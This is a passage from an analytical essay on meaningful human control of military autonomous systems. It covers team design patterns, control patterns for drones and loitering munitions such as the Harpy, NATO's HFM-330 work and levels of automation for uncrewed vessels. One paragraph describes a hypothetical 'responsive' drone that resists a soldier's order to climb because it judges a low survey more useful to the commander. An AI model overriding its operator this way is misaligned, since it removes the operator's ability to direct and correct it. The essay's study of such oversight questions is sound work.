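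The leash study's list of interactions is a record, but the researchers also wrote up co-adaptation itself as a design pattern, to use when partners don't know the best strategy and much of the task is hard to put into words. They warn that people may make mistakes while they adapt, such as climbing onto a heavy part that a robot arm cannot hold with their added weight. The pattern prescribes that partners adapt to each other but doesn't specify the resulting arrangement. It cannot serve as a control arrangement, because who makes which decisions may change as the partners adapt.

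The rubble experiment shows that an accurate record of a team's behavior does not guarantee how the team will behave later. After five runs, an observer could accurately report that in a typical team the robot picks up every rock it can, while the human waits and then clears the small ones. In the sixth run a brown rock appears, which can fall on the victim if the team clears everything, and habits that worked before often fail. Over the last three runs, the robot turns more often to its other two strategies. The first five runs could not have shown how the team would deal with a rock it had never encountered.

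More observation would help, since a habit that persists across many different situations is more reliable than one seen in a single level. *A Design Pattern Language for Hybrid Intelligent Teams* (Tajaddini, Brinkman and colleagues, 2021) proposes building a pattern into a concrete system to see how closely the system's behaviour matches it. But if the machine keeps learning, the result applies only to the version the researchers tested. Machines that finish training before deployment avoid this part of the problem, though the people who work with them still change.

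Van Zoelen, van den Bosch and Neerincx suggest storing interaction patterns as rules once they have succeeded several times, and revising them when necessary. A record of what a team did would then become a rule for what it should do, which someone could check. TU Delft likewise says its method aims to generate patterns from "successful recurring behaviors". Who defines success then matters a great deal. The drone's habit of climbing early protects the villagers' privacy, so a team would probably store it. But the stored rule would also make permanent an arrangement in which the soldier has stopped looking at the screen.

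## 2024: five patterns of human control

Jurriaan van Diggelen, Christine Boshuijzen-van Burken and Hussein Abbass describe five patterns of meaningful human control in a paper for AISoLA 2024, a conference whose proceedings appeared in 2025. They specify what a person has to know for each pattern to work. They also examine when a soldier who has stopped watching the screen still controls a drone, which may be the case as long as the instructions given before launch cover whatever the drone meets.

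The five new patterns describe how a person's decision reaches the machine and link each route to a mental state, whereas the ten patterns in the 2023 chapter by van Diggelen and colleagues assign moral tasks to humans or machines. The three researchers argue that people have meaningful control over a machine only if they have the attention and knowledge to control it and the machine behaves predictably enough in its surroundings. They want to turn "meaningful human control", a phrase from the weapons debate, into requirements that engineers can measure.

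### Control while the machine acts

In real-time control, the machine responds immediately to an operator's instructions. The control loop begins with the operator's situation awareness. The operator decides what the machine should do next and instructs it, and the machine does exactly that. The operator then sees the result, and the loop starts again. A swarm can take the machine's place if people can treat it as a single system.

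The paper's example is a small reconnaissance drone such as the Black Hornet, which one soldier can operate on the move. The soldier has to weigh civilians' privacy against the mission, so the screen must show enough of the situation for that judgement, and the controls must let the soldier act on it.

This pattern is coarser than TNO's earlier drawings, because it covers both teleoperation and supervisory control.

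Distributed real-time control is for operations too complex for one person to keep up with. It uses the same loop with several people, who share what they know and control the machine together. They need distributed situation awareness, which means that each member may know only part of the situation but the group together must know all of it. The example is the crew of a Reaper, a remotely piloted aircraft that can carry missiles and laser-guided bombs. A pilot and a sensor operator sit together in a ground station and stay in contact with a mission coordinator and an intelligence analyst.

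Complete awareness across the group is not enough, because the person who needs a piece of information may not have it. For example, the analyst might notice children near a target just as the pilot, who hasn't seen them, is about to fire. Van Diggelen and colleagues call communication within the crew essential, but a usable control arrangement would also have to specify who can halt an attack and how quickly the order must reach the pilot.

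### Control before the machine acts

The paper gives four reasons why real-time control may be impossible. The machine may have no radio link because it is under water or an enemy is jamming the signal. The mission may require radio silence. Events may move too fast for a person to react, as in defence against hypersonic missiles. Or there may be too many machines for people to steer.

In prior control, a person gives the machine a precise plan and the machine carries it out hours or days later. Van Diggelen had counted such delayed influence as control in his 2019 slides for NATO. The person gets no feedback during the mission, so the control is open-loop. Because the person cannot rely on awareness of the current situation, they need anticipatory awareness, the ability to foresee the morally relevant situations that the machine may meet.

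Anticipatory awareness goes further than the short-term projection in Endsley's model because it covers events with no visible connection to the present. In one of the paper's examples, someone at a base sends a drone to photograph a village from low altitude, along a route that avoids the sacred buildings. That person has made the moral decision about the buildings before take-off, but also has to consider that a funeral procession might cross the route.

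The main example of prior control is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, which is an uncrewed aircraft that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. The operator gives the Harpy the signature of a type of radar. According to the paper, it then searches for two hours and attacks a matching radar without further human involvement. Van Diggelen and colleagues consider this meaningful control if the operator foresaw the conditions correctly. They add that the time limit makes the conditions easier to predict and that the weapon is not meant for unpredictable places such as cities.

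In goal-based control, the person sets a goal and the machine works out the actions. This is for cases where nobody can write the plan in advance, because the right actions depend on what the machine finds or the list would be too long. The person still needs anticipatory awareness, as well as system understanding, which means knowing the machine well enough to predict how it will turn the goal into actions.

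System understanding doesn't require expertise in AI. For example, drivers who enter a destination into a navigation system can rely on it to choose a route that follows existing roads and obeys the traffic rules, without knowing how the software computes it. The paper's military example is *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film made to raise awareness of arms control, in which swarms of tiny drones use photographs of political opponents' faces to find and kill them.

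### Control through a team

Goal-based control requires operators to foresee every relevant situation and know how the machine would react in each. Van Diggelen and colleagues think this is infeasible for complex missions. Their alternative is human-machine teaming, in which people and machines coordinate when they need to and otherwise work without contact.

This pattern requires a mental state of justified team trust, meaning that people have good reason to believe the human and the machine will do the right things, coordinate when necessary and pursue the right goals. The loop runs from the teamwork back to the human, whose trust grows as the team gains experience. People have to stay ready to join in, whereas they can walk away after launching a Harpy.

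The example is a house search by two soldiers and two dog-shaped robots. The soldiers wait at the rear while the robots scout. One robot detects a hidden compartment, and the soldiers investigate it. The other uses its thermal camera to find an insurgent in a closet and guides the soldiers there to make the arrest.

In 2024, van Diggelen and colleagues judged that control through teaming was "not yet feasible". They thought the most sophisticated AI showed only elementary team behaviour, and that large language models had brought some progress but not enough. They were judging the systems of 2023 and early 2024, and software agents have since become much better at working in teams.

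### Twenty-seven combinations

The five patterns come from a grid with three dimensions: what people control, when they control it and who controls it. Each dimension has three options, which gives 27 combinations. The table shows roughly where the five patterns fall in the grid and what else each requires.

| Pattern | What is under control | When | Who controls | Further requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
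| Real-time control | The machine's actions | While it acts | One human | A reliable link, time to react, situation awareness |
| Distributed real-time control | The machine's actions | While it acts | Several humans | A reliable link, time to react, awareness shared across the group |
| Prior control | The machine's actions | Before it acts | One human | A predictable environment, anticipatory awareness |
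| Goal-based control | The machine's goal | Before it acts | One human | Anticipatory awareness, system understanding, AI that can explain its choices |
| Human-machine teaming | The joint activity | When the team needs to coordinate | Humans and machines | Justified trust, a human at the ready, a machine with the skills of a team member |

Van Diggelen and colleagues regard all 27 combinations as viable and give two more examples. A driver and a lane-assist system share the steering of a car, so both control its actions in real time. An operator who directs a ship by setting waypoints controls its goals in real time. They admit that their choice of five patterns may seem "somewhat arbitrary". They picked the ones that represent the most important classes of military systems in the debate on human control, so the best arrangement for a particular design may not be among them.

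Some sensible arrangements also span more than one cell. For example, a soldier might ban low flight over civilians before launch, which is prior control, but still make the final choice when civilians appear, which is real-time control. A designer would therefore have to choose a cell for each decision rather than one for the whole mission.

Every choice on the grid removes some requirements and adds others. Giving instructions beforehand removes the need for a communications link but requires a predictable environment. Setting a goal saves people from listing every action, but they have to predict what the machine's planner will do. Adding operators reduces the load on each of them but makes it harder to say who is responsible.

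The patterns are numbered by complexity, in the order of the table, and van Diggelen and colleagues want a compelling reason before anyone uses a higher-numbered one. A fast pace, radio silence, poor links and large numbers of machines favour higher-numbered patterns, while high risk and unpredictability favour lower-numbered ones. These conditions often occur together in war, since an enemy who jams the link is probably also doing other things that nobody foresaw. The researchers suggest that teaming could eventually combine the advantages of higher- and lower-numbered patterns, but that doesn't help missions that have to choose a pattern before such teams exist.

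### An underwater vehicle without a link

Suppose a navy wants an uncrewed underwater vehicle to map the mines in a channel. The vehicle will be submerged for six hours, and no signal can reach it during that time. This rules out real-time control, including the version distributed among several operators.

Prior control might work. Planners could specify a track, a depth and a rule that the vehicle photographs suspicious objects without touching them. They would have to foresee the currents, fishing nets and divers it might meet in those six hours. Tide tables and charts would help, but closing the channel to divers and fishing boats would probably help more, because it would make the environment more predictable.

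If wreckage makes a fixed track impractical, the planners could set a goal instead: map the channel, stay 50 metres from any diver and return before the battery runs out. They would then need to know how the vehicle trades off these aims, such as whether it would pass close to a diver to save power. Trials in similar waters could show this, as could software that displays the route the vehicle would choose in simulated situations. If nobody can work this out, the planners should go back to fixed tracks and accept a less complete map.

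Teaming would not solve the problem, even with a very capable vehicle, because a team has to coordinate when something unexpected happens, and the surface crew would have no way to do so.

If the navy also wants the vehicle to blow up the mines it finds, a mistake could kill a diver, whereas a mistake on a map can be corrected later. None of the five patterns fits this mission unless the planners can predict what the vehicle will identify as a mine. The navy could split the mission in two. The vehicle would surface and transmit its photographs, a person would choose which objects to destroy, and the vehicle would dive again with precise instructions. This takes longer, but the person decides about objects the vehicle has already found, and the planners' second forecast covers a much shorter time.

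### When the forecast is wrong

The operator of a Harpy may forecast the next two hours incorrectly. According to van Diggelen and colleagues, prior control is meaningful only if the operator's expectations match what the machine encounters. They say that an unforeseen funeral procession would reveal errors in anticipatory awareness that could cause a loss of control. By this standard, a Harpy that hits the right type of radar may still have been out of meaningful control, for instance if a family had taken shelter next to the radar.

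Under this standard, two operators could prepare in the same way and launch identical weapons at similar radars, yet only one would have meaningful control if a family took shelter next to one of the radars after launch. Neither operator could tell which of them had it, because no information comes back to them. Nobody could certify such an arrangement before launch, since whether it counts as control depends on later events.

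In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2026) argues instead that people can meaningfully control a weapon by limiting where, when and against what it operates, even if nobody can influence it after launch. People who set those limits carelessly still have control but misuse it. Wood compares them to someone who fires a gun blindly into the air. The shooter can't determine where each bullet lands but clearly controls the gun, and uses it negligently and criminally.

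Wood's view makes it harder for operators to escape blame by claiming that events took the weapon out of their control. It assumes that operators act in good faith and that the weapon does not learn during its mission. But if a blind shot counts as meaningful control, a commander who has to approve a weapon learns little from hearing that it is under meaningful control.

A practical compromise would be to judge the forecast by the evidence available at launch. Reviewers could ask how old the intelligence was, how long the weapon would search and how often similar forecasts had failed. They could then compare the forecast with what happened and use the result to set limits for later missions. This would make anticipatory awareness measurable, as van Diggelen and colleagues want.

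The length of the forecast matters on either view, and the two-hour figure is doubtful. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023) lists an endurance of nine hours. *HARPY*, a product page from Palladyne AI, which markets the weapon, also advertises missions of up to nine hours. The figures may refer to different versions, or the longer one may include the flight to the search area. That flight would still count toward the forecast, because the operator has to foresee conditions until the moment of attack, including any changes on the way.

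The manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, advertises "extended loitering capability" rather than short flights in its brochure *HARPY* (2025). The company says on its website that customers can launch the weapon without prior intelligence on the target's location. Launching this way is useful against mobile radars, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the operator has a detailed picture of where the weapon will strike.

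In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) describe how the human decides to destroy any enemy radar within a certain area and period, and the Harpy chooses which one. They argue that a larger area and a longer search make the result less predictable and so reduce human control. They recommend limiting both the search area and its duration.

The Harpy can abort an attack only if the target radar switches off, in which case Watts and Bode note that it returns to circling. Its seeker detects radio signals, so people sheltering next to a working radar would not make it turn away.

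The Harop, a close relative of the weapon, instead uses real-time control. It has a camera and a data link, so its operator can choose a target on video and call off the attack. The smaller Mini Harpy can work either way. IAI's *Mini HARPY* (2025) gives its endurance as one hour and lists a "man in the loop" as a way to avoid collateral damage. According to Watts and Bode, its radar seeker can direct the camera to a possible target so that the operator can inspect it first. The same weapon can therefore fall under different patterns on different missions, and a commander can't tell which one applies from its name alone.

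### From radar signatures to faces

Van Diggelen and colleagues reject the drones in *Slaughterbots* because an operator could not predict what they would do. The operator would need to know whether a drone attacks a target surrounded by bystanders, how it tells similar-looking people apart and what it does when it can't see a face clearly. The researchers think it unlikely that any operator could know all this, because both the situations and the facial recognition software are so complex.

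They also consider whether the operator could rely on the manufacturer and a certification agency. They conclude that this would not be meaningful control, because the operator has not made the moral decision, and the manufacturer and the agency are too far from the event to know its circumstances.

The film is a poor test case, because killing political opponents would be wrong even if the drones recognised every face perfectly. The same objection about control applies to a lawful target, and is clearer there. If an army gives a drone a photograph of an enemy commander, the mission may be legal, but the operator still doesn't know what the drone will do if the commander's brother walks past or the commander enters a crowded market.

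The distinction between the film's drones and the Harpy is also less clear than the paper suggests. The paper classifies the Harpy's instructions as actions and the photograph given to the drones as a goal, yet both weapons receive a description of a target, search for a match and attack it. Van Diggelen and colleagues acknowledge that actions and goals lie on a continuum. The more important difference is probably how well an operator can predict what will count as a match. A radar of a known type emits a characteristic signal, while a face looks different depending on the light, the angle and the person's age.

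So the objection doesn't apply equally to every goal-driven weapon. Wood describes an anti-tank weapon that can distinguish tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. Its users can keep it away from construction sites, or use it near farms only at night, when farmers are very unlikely to be driving their vehicles. They don't need perfect recognition, because they know which mistakes to expect and can use the weapon where and when those mistakes are unlikely. Nobody could reliably list the likely mistakes of the film's drones.

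Many real loitering munitions would raise the same concern if they attacked without human approval. Watts and Bode's catalogue classifies 13 of its 24 systems as anti-personnel weapons. Manufacturers advertise most of the 24 as having a human in the loop, so these nominally fall under real-time control. If that human were removed, operators would have to predict how the software picks out people, often in more complicated surroundings than a radar station. Bode and Watts want states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and to keep machine learning out of the targeting functions of loitering munitions.

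Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that this kind of knowledge is a legal matter, because fielding a system without sufficiently understanding its behaviour makes it impossible to comply with international humanitarian law and human rights law. It also warns that formal methods and simulations can only partially assess AI systems. If so, even good training cannot give operators a better understanding of a system than its tests provide.

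Van Diggelen and colleagues say that goal-based control would fail entirely for broader goals such as "win the battle". Such a goal allows so many actions that an operator could hardly predict which the machine would take.

### Machines as teammates

Trust is an odd basis for control, since a patient may have good reasons to trust a surgeon without controlling the operation. Van Diggelen and colleagues require the trust to be justified, which helps, but the justification has to come from evidence of what the machine does in various situations. That is much the same knowledge as system understanding, except that the human gains it by working with the machine. Trust earned in one kind of mission may also be unwarranted in another. For teaming to count as control, people would need to be able to change what the machine does and have good reasons for rarely doing so.

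In *Human control of AI systems*, Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024) argue for control through collaboration. They begin with the familiar weaknesses of supervision, including lost awareness and declining skills. Organisations may respond to the resulting errors by adding automation, which makes the problem worse. One of their examples is the American Patriot air defence system, which has fired on friendly forces. After an investigation, the US Army admitted that its operators commonly lost awareness of what was in the air.

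Tsamados and colleagues expect these problems to be worse with foundation models, the large, general-purpose AI models behind systems such as ChatGPT. These models process more than a person can check, do not reliably detect their own limits and can respond differently to the same request. A supervisor therefore struggles to know what normal behaviour looks like, let alone when to intervene.

They call intervention after something has gone wrong "negative control", and want to supplement it with "positive control", in which people help shape the system's behaviour throughout the task. In the village drone example, a soldier under negative control waits for a problem, while one under positive control discusses the route with the drone, redirects it and answers its questions, and so is more likely to be paying attention when civilians appear.

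They list four requirements for such a team:

- **Shared understanding:** The members have compatible ideas of the task, their roles and each other's limits.
- **Communication:** They tell each other about changes, such as a fault in the machine or an overloaded operator.
- **Commitment:** They can bind themselves to an action, so that a departure from it may reveal a malfunction or an attack.
- **Conventions:** They develop habits and norms that make their behaviour more predictable.

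Of the requirements, commitment contributes most directly to control. If a robot commits to searching the ground floor but then goes upstairs, a soldier can notice the deviation without understanding the robot's software.

The argument against pure supervision is stronger than the argument for teaming. Tsamados and colleagues concede that shared understanding is arguably the hardest requirement for foundation models to meet, because people cannot easily interpret or predict them. The unpredictability that undermines supervision would therefore also make teaming difficult. Tsamados and colleagues cite a review of 76 empirical studies of human-machine teams, which found a severe lack of testing in real-world settings. They also note that research on teaming has focused on performance rather than control, and that supervision might regain its role if AI became more predictable.

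Workload creates a conflict too. Van Diggelen and colleagues expect teaming to let one person manage several machines with less effort than real-time control requires. But positive control works by keeping the person involved, and a soldier talking with five drones may be no better informed than one watching five screens.

*Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, a paper by Chiou and Lee for a NATO meeting, also favours a relationship over simple supervision. They argue that complete control is unattainable in open environments, and that designers should pay attention to "responsivity", a machine's ability to anticipate what is needed and respond usefully. One of their preliminary criteria for responsivity is that the machine puts shared goals, such as the commander's, ahead of conflicting goals of the person working with it. If the soldier orders the drone to climb but the drone rates a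 low survey as more important to the commander, a very responsive drone might resist the order, so a team pattern would have to specify whether this is allowed.

The opposing concern is that the word "teammate" blurs responsibility. Van Diggelen and colleagues themselves warn that responsibility becomes harder to assign as more actors share control, and that indirect control gives people an opportunity to evade it. Chiou and Lee observe that people overloaded with information may hand a machine both their work and their feelings of responsibility for it. Wood does not discuss the house search, but he holds that machines in general are not agents, so they execute processes rather than make decisions. On that view, a robot that takes part in a search cannot share the blame for it.

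In the house search, the robot supposedly uses thermal imaging to identify "a hidden insurgent", but a thermal image only shows that someone is in the closet, not whether that person is a fighter or a frightened resident. If the robot reports an insurgent and the soldiers shoot a child, they may feel that they acted on a trusted teammate's word. Earlier successful searches with the robot would make them more likely to believe its report.

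Supporters of teaming can reply that the term describes coordination and does not give the robot any moral status. People can also share work without sharing responsibility equally, as a surgeon and a trainee do. This reply is reasonable if the pattern lists each human's responsibilities separately from the division of work. The paper's pattern for the house search leaves these responsibilities open. It would have to specify that the robot reports a person rather than an insurgent, which soldier must check before anyone uses force, and who can stop the robots.

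## 2019 to 2026: human control in NATO studies and allied use

From about 2019, NATO research groups tried to define "meaningful human control" specifically enough for armies to use when buying robots. An army buying robots for house searches, for example, has to specify who can stop them, or the manufacturer will decide. The main group, HFM-330, included van Diggelen, Schulte, Donath, Miller and Shively, who had all worked on early team design patterns.

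| Activity | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HFM-ET-178 | Exploratory team | A definition of human control and six dimensions of it |
| HFM-322 | Workshop | Scenarios for discussing human control, with proceedings in 2023 |
| HFM-377 | Symposium on human control in information warfare | Papers, including a British and an American one discussed below |
| HFM-330 | Research task group, over four years | Draft requirements, and a final report in December 2025 |

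### Requirements with blanks

The exploratory team's six dimensions appear in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper by Boardman and McNeish of Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory. A person's control can increase or decrease along each dimension during a mission. HFM-330 later drafted system requirements for all six. The table shortens these drafts, and its last column illustrates them with the village drone.

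| Dimension | The system must provide | What the drone's buyer would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | Sufficient freedom to affect its behaviour | Whether the soldier can order a detour as well as a climb |
| Ability to influence the system | Sufficient functions to change its behaviour, and ways to limit its effects, such as by time or area | Which commands work in flight and which only before launch |
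| Time | Sufficient time to understand, predict, decide and act | How many seconds pass between civilians appearing on screen and the drone reaching them |
| Understanding of the situation | Information for a sufficiently accurate picture of the present, and of later situations in which nobody supervises the system | How many of the people in view the soldier may miss |
| Understanding of the system | Information for a sufficiently accurate picture of its state | Whether the soldier can tell that the camera's detection software has failed |
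| Prediction | Information to predict its behaviour with sufficient accuracy | How often the soldier must be right about the drone's next move |

HFM-330 put each "sufficient" in square brackets, and each project has to replace it with a measurable criterion. Boardman and McNeish define a requirement as an unambiguous statement that is testable or measurable. By that definition, most of the drafts become requirements only when a project adds those criteria. The acceptance tests would probably involve users working with the system in live or simulated missions.

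The drafts also refer to "an appropriately trained human(s)" without specifying which one. In a crew like the Reaper's, a system could satisfy the drafts by informing the analyst even if the pilot has to decide. A team design pattern can fill this gap by specifying who decides and what that person has to know. The number of seconds still has to come from trials.

An earlier definition by Boardman and Butcher described human control as the ability to make timely, informed choices that enable "the best possible operational outcomes". The definition that HFM-330 adopted, which van Diggelen had already presented in 2019, includes preventing undesired effects on the environment, whether immediate or later. The change matters for the villagers because, under the earlier definition, a soldier who can steer the drone to the best photographs has control even if nothing on the screen shows whose courtyard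 is in them.

In its summary of the HFM-377 symposium, NATO STO called for "robust evaluation metrics" for human control. A buyer who needed specific values could not simply look them up.

### Seventeen methods and a bow tie

HFM-330's final report is NATO STO's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*. It is dated December 2025, and NATO released it on 14 January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*. The group classifies control along three dimensions:

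- **When:** in real time or beforehand
- **By whom:** by one person or by several
- **What:** directly or indirectly

This gives eight combinations. The grid by van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass has 27 because it includes a third option on each dimension.

The scenarios in the report include an armed ground robot in a tunnel. Real-time control is hard there because rock and concrete block radio signals. Before the robot enters, planners may have to decide what it is allowed to do if it loses contact, even though they know little about who is inside.

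The group identified 17 potential methods for ensuring human control. They range from design guidelines to measures of situation awareness and organisational training, according to a summary by Nordic Defence Sector. The group stressed that no solution works everywhere, and hoped the methods would form the basis for further research into practical solutions. Neither Nordic Defence Sector nor GovConExec lists team design patterns among the methods or reports that any of the methods were tested.

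In their 2023 chapter, van Diggelen and colleagues include patterns in a similar collection of methods. They use patterns only to describe the large-scale design options, and use other methods for analysis and evaluation.

Boardman and McNeish's account of a system's life cycle also includes many activities that a team design pattern does not cover. They use a framework by Verdiesen and colleagues that has nine cells, formed by three layers (governance, socio-technical and technical) and three periods (before, during and after deployment). Dividing functions between humans and machines is one of several activities in the cell for the socio-technical layer before deployment. Other cells contain legal reviews, rules of engagement, checks on training data, limits for a particular mission and analysis of incidents. Patterns can inform some of these activities, for instance by showing which handovers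 operators need to practise, but they do not replace them.

HFM-330's life cycle runs from law and policy through design, testing, training and the mission to a debrief, and can return to an earlier stage at any time. Suppose engineers retrain the drone's detection software after a month of flights. The soldier still supervises and the drone still surveys, so the pattern stays the same. But the soldier may have learned that the old software missed people in the shade, and the new version misses people on bicycles instead. Boardman and McNeish consider user feedback particularly important after retraining, and they expect fast reassessments during an operation to be difficult.

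Boardman and McNeish warn that people may control each system separately and still lose control of the whole. For example, one soldier might order a drone over the village to climb to protect a family's privacy, just as another soldier's drone descends through the same airspace. The drones would collide even though both obeyed their orders, and a separate design pattern for each soldier and drone would not show the problem.

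The group's "holistic bowtie model" deals with this by putting the human-machine team in a larger setting. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024) developed the model in *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*. Six of the ten authors belonged to HFM-330. The model is a map shaped like a bow tie, with meaningful human control at its centre, and it relates that control to ability, authority, responsibility, autonomy and accountability. It extends from a single human-machine system to systems of systems, organisations, societies and the global environment.

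The stock market crash of 6 May 2010 shows why the wider layers matter. Flemisch and colleagues attribute it partly to large numbers of trading programs, which traded at a speed and on a scale that people could no longer manage. The failure came from how the programs affected each other, so it could have happened even if each firm supervised its own program sensibly. Regulators responded with rules for the market, which is a different layer of the map.

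The model helps identify people who affect control but do not appear in a diagram of the team, such as the official who approves the training data. But because it covers almost anything that influences a military system, at scales from one operator to the planet, a commander can't use it to determine which influence to deal with first or how much control is enough.

### Briefings, workshops and weapons in service

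In the American paper *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025), Madison, McDowell and colleagues expect software to quickly generate many possible plans for a commander. They propose team design patterns for modernising the procedures of headquarters staff. They worry that commanders could end up supervising recommendations they don't understand well enough to challenge.

Commanders already have ways to control subordinates they cannot watch. In a confirmation briefing, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent before they begin, so the commander can correct misunderstandings. In a back briefing, they explain in detail how they will carry out the mission, including routes, timings, risks and any further resources they need. Madison and colleagues argue that such procedures give today's commanders acceptable, though not absolute, control.

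A staff pattern could similarly require planning software to list the objective it used, the limits it applied and the risks it accepted before anyone acts on a plan. This would be weaker evidence than a good briefing from an officer. A program can restate an order perfectly while its planning component uses a slightly different objective, so the staff would also have to check the plan against the list.

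Madison and colleagues illustrate the procedures with operations in which those procedures failed. At Nasiriyah in 2003, units relied on radio without face-to-face briefings, and an American A-10 aircraft attacked a Marine unit by mistake. In Kunduz in 2015, American forces bombed a Doctors Without Borders hospital and killed 42 people. The forces had not followed the rules of engagement correctly or positively identified the target. People made the decisions in both cases, so assigning a decision to a human is not enough to make it a good one.

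Madison and colleagues' paper is a proposal, and they call the commanders' interfaces they describe "notional". The Norwegian comparison by Stensrud and colleagues of ways to organise an F-35 and its drone wingman involved officers, but in workshops rather than missions. Boardman and McNeish's paper is an overview of research sponsored by the British defence ministry, and they state that it does not represent the ministry's policy.

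These three papers show that researchers outside the Netherlands find patterns or closely related ideas useful, but not that any armed force operates a system designed with a team design pattern. Some weapons in service fit the patterns well, including the Goalkeeper gun and the Harpy, but both are decades older than the patterns, which researchers later used to describe them.

### What a treaty would need

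In November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. In 2023, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a binding instrument. Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass quote the appeal, in which the two demanded that humans keep control "in life and death decisions".

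Negotiators have many terms for human control. Boardman and McNeish list four verbs, five adjectives and nine nouns in use, which can be combined into 180 phrases, such as "ensuring appropriate human judgment" and "preserving meaningful human control". The British government opposes weapons without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". It makes sense for control to depend on context, since a gun that shoots down missiles leaves less time for decisions than a drone over a village. But unless someone has stated what each context requires, it is hard to show that anyone has violated such a rule.

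The meaning of an agreed phrase can also shift. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic required every driver to be able at all times "to control his vehicle or to guide his animals". The drafters were presumably thinking of carts and cattle, but Flemisch and colleagues describe how the reference to animals opened a loophole for automated cars, because a rider controls a horse without determining each of its steps.

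Patterns could help negotiators discover what they disagree about before they sign. A draft rule that required real-time control of every attack would ban the Harpy, which gets no instructions after launch. It might also ban Goalkeeper's autonomous mode, depending on whether a sailor who can switch the gun off counts as controlling each shot. A draft that accepted prior control without further conditions would allow a Harpy to search for hours over a large area. Delegations that agree on "human control" might well disagree about these cases.

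Legal reviewers would need more than a pattern to decide whether a particular weapon complied. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Kwik, 2022) proposes a framework with five elements: awareness, weaponeering (matching a weapon and its settings to a target), control of the context, predictability and accountability. The elements support each other. For example, operators can better predict a weapon's effects if they know the weapon and its surroundings and restrict where it operates.

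A pattern can contribute to three of these by specifying what each person must know before a decision, which limits someone has to set before launch, and who has authority in each phase. Knowing who had authority helps investigators reconstruct what happened, though it does not settle who is legally liable. A pattern contributes much less to weaponeering and predictability, which depend on the particular weapon and target. For instance, a pattern might give an operator the power to abort an attack during the weapon's final dive. If the dive takes eight seconds and operators in trials need ten to abort, the weapon would fail a rule requiring a chance to abort, even though the pattern includes one.

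People can have effective control and use it unlawfully. Flemisch and colleagues give the example of a drug dealer who controls an attack dog effectively. HFM-330's definition, read literally, covers the dealer because the dog produces the effect he wants. Likewise, a commander who orders an unlawful attack and gets the intended result has had plenty of control. A pattern can help show that the commander made the decision, but whether the attack was lawful depends on the target, the expected harm to civilians and what the commander knew at the time.

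## 2026: patterns with a level of automation for each step

Team design patterns give designers a format but little help in deciding which patterns to write. Someone planning a fleet of uncrewed boats could draw one pattern in which the crew approves every task and another in which the boats patrol alone, without noticing a better arrangement in between. In September 2026, van Tuijn and colleagues published a framework to help designers build a consistent set of patterns. The framework gives designers a common scale, with terms that engineers, commanders and policy-makers can also use.

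### Eight levels and four steps

The scale comes from NASA. In *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy* (2003), Proud, Hart and Mrozinski described their work on flight-management software for a future crewed spacecraft. They complained that existing tests measured how intelligent a finished system was, when designers needed to know how autonomous each function should be.

Proud and colleagues divided each function into four steps borrowed from the military strategist John Boyd: observe (gather and filter data), orient (interpret the data and make predictions), decide (rank the options) and act (carry one out). Each step has its own scale, from 1 (the human does everything) to 8 (the computer does everything and shows the human nothing). They warned that a 5 for acting does not involve the same costs or training as a 5 for orienting.

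Van Tuijn and colleagues named the eight levels, marked each as in, on or out of the loop, and drew pictures in which the sizes of the human and machine icons roughly show which has more authority.

| Level | Name | The human's part | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Mission delegation | Sets the mission goal, then gets no reports and cannot intervene | Out |
| 7 | Mission delegation with veto | Sets the mission goal, gets reports only when the context requires them, and can override an action only after it has begun | On |
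| 6 | Goal delegation | Sets several goals, gets reports on what the machine does, and can override an action only after it has begun | On |
| 5 | Play delegation | Sets goals and constraints, and has a limited time, which depends on the situation, to veto the predefined "play" that the machine selects | On |
| 4 | Task delegation | Chooses among the machine's proposals, but the machine goes ahead with its own choice after a preset time | In |
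| 3 | Informed | Creates and assigns the tasks, and can approve or intervene at any stage | In |
| 2 | Operated | Does every step, with the machine as a tool | In |
| 1 | Human | Does every step without automation | "Is the loop" |

A designer can choose a different level for each step, so eight levels and four steps give 8⁴ = 4,096 combinations, only eight of which use the same level throughout. The framework makes it easier to describe these combinations than to choose among them. NASA's engineers developed a questionnaire for choosing a level. Their first version reduced all the answers to a single level. They came to see this as a flaw, because people may distrust a function that would be cheap to automate, or trust one that isn't worth the expense. The TNO researchers instead wrote a few patterns and showed them to naval experts.

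Mixing levels also complicates the loop labels. The framework labels level 4 "in the loop", which requires the operator to be actively engaged in every step. An operator who makes decisions at level 4 but leaves the observing to software at level 6 doesn't meet that requirement.

### Several vessels under one operator

The test case was naval surveillance with several uncrewed surface vessels. The researchers first wrote two patterns that each use a single level of automation. In the task delegation pattern (level 4), the software might propose sending a vessel to inspect an unknown boat, and the operator decides whether the task is suitable. The researchers think this pattern is achievable in the near future. In the goal delegation pattern (level 6), which they expect later, the operator might ask the software to watch a strait. The software then generates its own tasks, starts the best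 one and informs the operator.

The third pattern mixes the two levels. Suppose an unidentified speedboat approaches the fleet:

1. **Observe (level 6):** The software collects the sensor data, filters it and moves the speedboat to the top of the list. The operator can call up the detailed data.
2. **Orient (level 6, with level 4 transparency):** The software labels the speedboat a possible threat and explains why. The operator can check this against an unfiltered view in which the relevant items are highlighted.
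3. **Decide (level 4, with level 6 explanations):** The software ranks possible responses, such as following the speedboat or blocking its path, and gives its reasons. The operator can overrule the ranking by creating a different action.
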